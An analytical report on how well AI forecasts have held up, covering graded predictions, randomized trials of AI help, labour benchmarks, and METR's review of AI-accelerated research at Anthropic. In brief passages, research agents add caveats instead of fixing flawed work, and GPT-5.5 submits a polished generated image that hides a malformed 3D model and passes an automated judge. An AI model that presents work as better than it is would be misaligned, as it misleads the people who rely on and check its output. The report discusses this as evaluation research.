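| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent 4-minute film | Not yet | Make a festival-quality film of over 10 minutes | Not done |
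| Game design | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal from scratch | Disputed |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of her ten milestones should be reached by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). By mid-August, two clearly had been, and a generous count would add the visual novel and the mathematics paper. These results are compatible with good calibration so far. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected, but this figure is an impression, because she had set probabilities only for the end of the year. She also warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. The wedding, by contrast, requires reliability and judgment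 over a long project, and AI was still far from managing it.

She also predicted that the best ECI score would be 169 at the end of the year. When she made the forecast, the best score was 154 and rising by 15.5 points a year, so she was extending the trend. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, very close to the trend line. She forecast 24 hours for METR's 50 percent time horizon, but by early March she thought that was clearly too low.

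In 2025 Cotra had erred in the other direction, overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey, according to Planned Obsolescence. The exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced o3's much higher score about a week after she made her forecast. Her results are therefore another exception to Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated progress.

Todd underestimated AI progress. He counts three of the capability figures in his March 2025 article as on track and three or four as too low. Of the five forecasts he later made for the LEAP panel and reviewed in October 2026, the outcome fell within his interval for three, and the other two forecasts were much too low. If these were 80 percent intervals, a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about one time in four, so five results show little about his calibration. His worst miss was on the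 Millennium Prize Problems. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by December 2027, slightly less than the median expert's 10 percent, although on other questions he expected faster progress than most people.

### Forecasts without probabilities

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. Two years later, the maintainer of an online scorecard for the essay graded eight of its main predictions, rating three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

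The prediction that spending on computing would rise towards a trillion dollars did best, because investment was ahead of the forecast. The grader also judged that models were on track to outpace college graduates across knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, as predicted, based mainly on a score of about 83 percent on GDPval, a test of professional tasks. This grade is generous, because a high score on set tasks does not show that a model can do a graduate's whole job.

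Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake was predicting that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. The grader found that Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best private ones. A reader correctly objected that the best models were still private, but the grader marked the prediction wrong because Aschenbrenner's case for guarding AI secrets depends on the broader claim that open models would fade. If the grader had judged only whether the best models were private, the essay would have had no wrong predictions.

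The annual State of AI Report has a much longer record. It has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses (State of AI Report, 2026). That is a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half.

The authors give no probabilities, so this 48 percent hit rate can't show how good they are at forecasting. It would be excellent if each event had a 20 percent chance and poor if each had an 80 percent chance. The authors say most of their predictions are for unlikely events, but readers have to estimate how unlikely.

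Differences between subjects are more informative. With half credit for partial hits, the authors scored 75 percent on products, adoption and company behaviour and 63 percent on research, but only 38 percent each on investment and geopolitics. These figures cover the predictions from 2018 to 2024, which include only four on investment and four on geopolitics. Many of the predictions that missed came true later than forecast. For example, the authors predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked the prediction wrong in 2019, but it had come true by 2022.

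### Claims by company leaders and sceptics

The table lists well-known claims from both sides, graded by the same standard. A claim counts as missed if its deadline has passed and the evidence does not show that it came true. Claims without a deadline stay open unless the evidence has refuted them.

| Claim | Deadline | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed |
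| Amodei, January 2025: AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Musk, late 2024: AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Zuckerberg, April 2025: "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" | April 2026 | Too vague |
| Marcus: a forecast of major AI results in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | None | Wrong |
| Karpathy, October 2025: human-level AI is about a decade away | About 2035 | Open |
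| LeCun: language models will not lead to human-level AI | None | Open |

#### Amodei and the share of code

Amodei made his claim about code at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025, saying "we'll be there in three to six months" (WYSU, 2025). He added that in 12 months AI might be "writing essentially all of the code" (Fortune, 2025). He did not say whose code he meant, and Fortune took him to mean everyone's.

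ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* checked the claim after six months and concluded that it had not come true, but noted that AI's share of code across many industries would be hard to measure. The best company figure it cited was Google's, at more than 25 percent in late 2024. Around the end of 2025, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, said Claude had written all his code changes in the previous month. He is far from a typical programmer, but his experience shows that the claim was much closer to the truth for heavy users than for the industry as a whole.

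Even if the 90 percent figure is correct, AI may not be replacing any of programmers' work. A programmer might still write 1,000 lines a month by hand while AI writes another 9,000 lines of tests and one-off scripts.

#### Other claims by company leaders

Gizmodo paraphrases Musk's claim, so his exact words may have been more cautious. As reported, the claim was wrong under any broad definition of intelligence. In March 2026, three months after his deadline, the best models scored under 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which members of the public could solve.

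Amodei's January 2025 claim at Davos is the most useful of the leaders' claims because it can clearly be proved wrong. He said that "we will have" such systems "by 2026 or 2027". His better-known statement that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 is almost impossible to refute, because "could" allows for any later date. Zuckerberg's claim is also hard to test, because it covers a single project, he said both "probably" and "maybe", and outsiders can't measure how much of the project's development AI does.

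Altman and Amodei have also retreated from earlier warnings about job losses (The Decoder, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*).

#### Claims by sceptics

In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, forecast major AI results in mathematics, and Todd reports that Marcus dismissed the forecast as "pure fantasy". OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result from September 2026, which mathematicians seem to accept, refutes Marcus if he meant that AI could not contribute to mathematics of this kind. Marcus also called *AI 2027* a work of fiction and some of its conclusions science-fiction nonsense. It is too early to grade this criticism, because he was mainly attacking events that *AI 2027* places in 2027 or later.

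Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained his longer timelines on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. When Patel asked what was holding agents back, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." This was a fair description of many agents at the time. Coding agents then improved quickly, and within six months Kokotajlo and colleagues reported a surge in their usefulness and popularity. But Karpathy had not predicted that agents would stay unreliable, so this improvement does not refute his estimate of a decade.

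Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI. Progress in mathematics and programming is some evidence against his view, since he expects them to hit fundamental limits. But only a human-level system that is mainly a language model would refute his claim, and people would probably disagree about whether to count a system that combined a language model with memory, tools and other software.

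### Does everything take up to three times as long?

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He says anyone who assumed their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

Coding agents fit this rule. Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks that prediction as missed, but if the surge in coding agents in early 2026 counts, he was only a few months late, at least for programming. Amodei's 90 percent claim fits the rule in the case of Claude Code's creator, who passed that share within about ten months. For code in general, Amodei had until September 2026 under the rule, and no industry-wide count shows whether AI had reached 90 percent by then. Musk's deadline was about a year away, so under the rule he has until about the end of 2027.

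The rule does much worse on older predictions. Musk said almost every year from 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away, and he was still saying so in 2025. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists similar examples from early AI researchers. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can within 20 years, and about 60 years have now passed.

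Todd's rule may still be useful for short-term forecasts about programming and mathematics, where recent progress has been fast. But he worked it out after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new predictions. It is also too imprecise to help much with dates, since it turns a forecast of two years into a range of two to six.

Repeated predictions can also make a forecaster's record look better than it is. Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) says Amodei predicted in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026 that AI would automate software engineering within about six months. This overstates the repetition, because predicting that AI will write 90 percent of the code is a weaker claim than predicting that it will automate the whole job. The general complaint is still sound, because someone who makes a new six-month prediction every six months will eventually be right if the event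 ever happens. A fair record has to include all the earlier misses.

### How grading choices change a record

People who grade their own forecasts know what they meant, which helps when the wording is unclear but also makes it easier to be lenient. Cotra counted her mathematics prediction as beaten "in spirit" because AI agents had proved new theorems. The prediction was about writing the paper, though, and several readers replied that the agents could not explain their research well enough to do that. In August she described the Slay the Spire 2 task as matching a top player with 50 hours of practice, a limit that is not in her January list. AI had failed the task under either description, so the change did not affect the grade.

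Partial credit gives forecasters who grade themselves even more freedom. The State of AI Report counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the ten predictions in its 2025 edition. The success rate is 20 percent if partial hits count as misses, 45 percent with half credit and 70 percent if they count as hits. The report gives a reason for every grade, so readers can recalculate the score by a stricter rule.

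Two graders can reach opposite conclusions from the same events when a prediction is vague. *AI 2027* describes agents in 2025 that "function more like employees", and its authors rated this fairly accurate because programmers were using agents more autonomously. AI Forecast Ledger, an independent site, marked Altman's similar claim about agents joining the workforce as missed. Both grades are defensible because neither prediction specified how many agents had to do how much work.

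A tracker's success rate can depend more on which predictions it includes than on how it grades them. AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public forecasts, and only one of its five settled forecasts, the Olympiad gold medal, had come true by August 2026. People often repeat a forecast because it is extreme, so a list of loud forecasts will probably contain more misses than a random sample. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions accepts only forecasts that are open or already wrong, so its success rate is always zero.

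Collections of failed scepticism have the opposite bias. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, cites a long record of people saying AI would never do things it later did. But a claim that AI will never do something can only be refuted or stay open, so it never counts as a hit. A leader's prediction with a deadline can be a hit, but it is a miss if the event comes even a month late. Counting misses therefore penalises sceptics who say "never" and leaders who name a date, but not anyone who says only that something "could" happen.

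## Controlled trials and tests on realistic work

Claims such as Amodei's about code are hard to grade partly because nobody knows how the same work would have gone without AI. Randomized trials provide that comparison by randomly assigning which people may use AI, or on which tasks. The best-known trials found that AI helped little or not at all, although forecasters had expected it to help a lot.

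### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers completed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code.

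Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. Economists and machine-learning experts were even further off, forecasting average reductions of 39 and 38 percent.

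The programmers were wrong about whether AI would help, but they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

Screen recordings show that with AI, programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, but spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests that AI helped less when programmers already knew what to change. Inexperience with Cursor is a less likely cause, because the 44 percent who had used it before were slowed about as much as the rest.

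Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. Earlier experiments found large gains on simpler, artificial tasks, including a 56 percent speedup in writing a basic web server. Models have probably seen many such programs in training, and writing one doesn't require years of experience with a project.

### The follow-up and the programmers who refused

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these estimates the following February:

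| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new figures point towards a speedup, but both intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable. More programmers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

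Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to 9 hours and the other five to 2 hours, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45 percent. If she submits only the first five tasks because she doesn't want to do the others without AI, the trial will show a saving of 10 percent. Randomization doesn't correct this, because she withholds the tasks before any are randomly assigned.

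METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Some participants also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken.

METR thinks that AI probably sped up these programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are too low. This is plausible, but the refusals to work without AI are weak evidence that it speeds up work. The programmers in the first trial also liked AI and thought it saved time, and some said it made work less tiring. People may refuse to give up a tool that makes work less tiring even if it saves them few hours.

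### Beginners in a biology laboratory

AI might help beginners more than experts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to a group that could use the internet without AI.

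The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent), a success-rate ratio of 0.79. The 95 percent interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The trial therefore does not show that AI was useless for this work.

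Other results favor AI slightly. On the cell-culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main results had proved uninformative, so the estimate is only suggestive.

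The models scored well on biology benchmarks, but experts wrote most of the benchmark questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

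Some tests measure whether AI can produce finished work without a human user. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The freelancers' fees totaled $144,000, according to The Decoder. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, and the AI succeeds if they decide a paying client would find its version at least as good.

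The best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects (6) when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent (38 projects), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.3 percent. Better models don't account for all of the increase, because the newer ones also ran in a stronger harness, with professional software and a second agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 for most projects, compared with $50 for the other two.

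AI models score much higher on OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which uses tasks from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare the AI's output with a professional's. At launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on 47 percent of tasks and GPT-5 on 38.8 percent, according to CoinGeek. The scorecard for Aschenbrenner's essay later gave a figure of about 83 percent.

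More recent GDPval results are hard to compare with that figure. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* ranks models with Elo ratings based on blind comparisons between pairs of outputs. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1890, which shows how it ranks among AI models but not how often it matches a professional.

The two tests came out within weeks of each other, but the best scores were 47 percent on GDPval and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference probably comes from the type of work. GDPval mostly asks for documents, slides and spreadsheets, which language models handle well, while many Remote Labor Index projects need design or video software. Neither score is an estimate of how much of a job AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness,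 but point out that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified allows a more direct comparison of test scores with real standards, because its problems come from projects whose maintainers can still review the fixes. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 fixes by AI models, without telling them who had written each one. For each AI fix that passed the benchmark's automated tests, the maintainers decided whether they would accept it into the project.

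Maintainers also disagree with one another and change their minds. To account for this, METR had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68 percent. METR then divided the AI acceptance rates by this rate, so a model whose fixes were accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the automated tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests.

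Some rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models can't produce acceptable work, since each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer can usually revise a fix after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections.

The maintainers' scores also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores. This difference would matter a great deal for forecasts, but the evidence for it is weak. When METR leaves out GPT-5, the only model in the sample that was not the best on the benchmark at its release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year and is far from statistically significant.

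### Research without a fixed answer

Of all kinds of work, the transformative scenario depends most on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

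Both agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

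Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own approach to the same question, which could have made them less receptive to another. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex produced nearly all the same failures, so the result does not depend entirely on one model or harness.

These failures are compatible with the mathematical results of autumn 2026. OpenAI's agents had an exact statement to prove about the Navier–Stokes equations, and Lean could check the proof. In the research experiment, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question and when they had enough.

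### Why high scores may not carry over

A benchmark has a fixed scoring rule, but at work people often have to find out what counts as a good result. A programmer, for example, may know that a fix must stop a crash but not that the maintainers also want it to follow an older design. METR reports that AI agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole than when it scores the work with an automatic test.

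Benchmark tasks usually include all the information needed to solve them. In a real project, only colleagues know some of it. The programmers in METR's first trial said that AI did not use important unwritten knowledge about their code. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do better on GDPval when they receive more context, so part of this problem can be solved, although someone has to spend time writing the context down.

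Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a job has 20 independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, and any mistake spoils the result, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

This system would score 95 percent on a test of single steps but finish only about one job in three. If it improved to 99 percent on each step, its test score would rise by only 4 percentage points, but its success rate on whole jobs would more than double, to 82 percent. Scores on a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore fail to show a large gain in usefulness as well as a large shortfall. The system would also reach 82 percent if it still made mistakes on 5 percent of steps but noticed and repaired four out of five of them.

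Results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, fit this pattern. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4 percent overall but passes only 45.9 percent of the tasks. The overall score appears to include credit for partly finished work, which an employer might not pay for.

In the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. This doesn't fit well with the idea that every extra hour of work adds more chances to fail. Human hours are a poor measure of how many steps are difficult for AI. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they cannot transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

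Checking AI output also takes time, which can cancel out the time that AI saves. Suppose a task takes a worker 60 minutes by hand. With AI, she spends 5 minutes on the prompt and 15 on checking the answer, and in half of cases she has to reject it and do the task herself. On average she needs 5 + 15 + 30 = 50 minutes, so she saves 10. A colleague who knows the project well can do the task by hand in 30 minutes. If he spends as long on prompting and checking and rejects answers as often, he needs 5 + 15 + 15 = 35 minutes on average, 5 more than without AI. This may partly explain why the experienced programmers in METR's trial took longer with AI.

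AI cannot yet reliably check the work of other AIs. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older models. When it graded newer models, it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the share that human judges passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are still weak at using such software.

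### How the forecasts compare

Most forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but expected too much uplift from AI. The clearest case is the programmers' trial, where forecasts of a 24 to 39 percent time saving all fell far outside the confidence interval.

In the biology trial, experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 percent of people would finish the core tasks with AI and 12 percent without it. Both figures were much too high, partly because the forecasters had underestimated how hard the tasks were with or without AI. They expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the trial's interval, whose upper end is 2.62.

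Kirgis and colleagues also surveyed twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, a reasonable forecast. But the respondents were too pessimistic about engineering. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which did not happen. People seem to find it easier to predict that AI will lack judgment than how much it can do without it.

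### Outdated models and other limits

A trial with people takes months to run and analyse, and by then the models have changed. Programmers in the first METR trial used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.6, released a year later, had about 12 times its time horizon. The biology trial used models from mid-2025, and the newest model in the maintainers' review was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Fable 5 nearly doubled Opus 4.8's score on the Remote Labor Index, so the research experiment might also have gone better with a newer model. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with Fable 5 and other models.

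Old trials are still useful evidence about causes. For example, checking an answer takes time whichever model wrote it, though a better model changes how often the checker finds a mistake. But the 19 percent slowdown does not measure the effect of AI on programmers in late 2026.

Trials that fix the tasks in advance also miss work that people would attempt only with AI. Some of METR's programmers said they had begun to choose different kinds of tasks. Time saved on one task need not raise a firm's output, which also depends on review, sales and other work. In most tests of AI working alone, nobody answers the agent's questions or asks for a second draft, so these tests may underestimate what a person and a model can do together.

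METR is considering other designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and fixed tasks that everyone must do. It could also assign each programmer to work either with AI on every task or without it on every task. Nobody could then hold back individual tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and METR would need a larger sample to detect the same effect.

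## Records from inside AI companies

Unlike most trials, records from inside AI companies cover the newest models, including unreleased ones. Some of this evidence became public in late 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This seems to conflict with data from OpenAI and Google, which suggest that AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on real tasks inside those companies only when the work would take a person 9 to 16 minutes.

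### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026). METR published the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

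The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models gained AECI points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year's progress on benchmarks equals that from October 2023 to October 2025.

The data include unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it covers newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says these models also make a lasting change in the trend more plausible than a single jump. But METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so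 its estimate depends on scores that Anthropic supplied.

#### Uncertainty in the estimate

The 95 percent interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and Brinsa points out that it ignores the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The index has no natural unit, so if the hardest tasks differ less in difficulty than METR assumed, recent models have improved less than their scores suggest.

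The estimate also depends on what counts as normal progress. For example, if Anthropic's models had gained 12 points a year until October 2025 and 24 a year afterwards, their pace would have doubled. But if other companies' models had gained 15 points a year until October 2025, Anthropic's new pace would be only 1.6 times theirs. METR thinks Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. When it included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible reasons for the difference: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

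METR's overall conclusion is therefore less precise than the AECI result. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. According to Zvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration before seeing the data, so it was probably not just confirming what it already believed.

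METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction, given in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers could exaggerate the acceleration. The acceleration could also be understated, because some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects outside the tests.

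#### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other companies.

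Zvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. Outsiders can't check this, and it may be too confident. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down; a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and might gain from appearing to progress quickly, but its own public estimate in August was lower than METR's.

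In that August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). The company also said it was less confident in this assessment than before because its task-based tests were nearly saturated. METR saw the private version of the report and calculated from one of its leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

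### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Companies have long improved their models by training them with more computing power each year. If Anthropic had started increasing computing power faster, that alone might have explained the faster rise in AECI scores. METR examined the training data and is confident that Anthropic did not do this.

METR then looked for signs that AI was helping. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. METR also saw data on the code that staff produced, Anthropic's spending on running AI agents, and which employees had contributed to which advances. AI helped mostly by assisting people. On its own, it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early "signs of life".

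There was evidence for other causes too. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR judged that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. METR makes clear that this is a subjective estimate, and much of the evidence behind it is not public.

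If Anthropic's rate of progress doubled, AI's own effect could be smaller or larger than a doubling, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Suppose the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the rate would have been 1.2, so AI made progress 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. This calculation assumes that Anthropic could have kept up its old pace without AI. If new improvements were becoming harder to find, the rate without AI might have fallen to 0.8, and AI would have made progress 2.5 times as fast.

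#### Growing inputs as a rival explanation

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. A company that hires more researchers, buys more data and runs more experiments should improve its models faster even without help from AI. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

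METR's finding on training compute does not rule this explanation out, because training is only one input, but the other inputs would have had to grow a lot. METR had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns. For example, if the pace of progress rises with the square root of inputs, a company needs four times the inputs to double its pace.

The two explanations also overlap. Companies pay to run AI agents, so an economist may count that spending as an input, while METR counts the resulting work as help from AI. To separate the two explanations, outsiders would need to know how much Anthropic spent on staff, experiments and agents, and METR's public report doesn't give enough detail. AI probably contributed substantially, but the 80 percent figure is much less certain than the finding that Anthropic's scores rose faster.

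### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave far higher estimates of AI's effect than METR did. In informal Slack polls, they voted by adding emoji to a message. Their average answer in October was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence.

METR's first trial of programmers showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a May review, METR (2026) criticized an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

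In another survey, participants told METR (2026) that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value may rise less than speed because people use AI for less important tasks, such as making charts they would not otherwise have bothered with. The same participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected it to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

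Even if the employees' figure is correct for some of their tasks, it is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and does not affect the rest, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a research project spends half its time on coding and analysis and the other half waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if AI did the coding and analysis instantly, the project would be only twice as fast.

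Anthropic's staff had earlier estimated that Mythos Preview made them 4 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if this applied to all their work, Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. The essay calls this very unlikely. Staff who answer "4" or "12" are probably thinking of tasks on which they use AI heavily, and perhaps of tasks they would not have attempted without it.

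### Code written by AI

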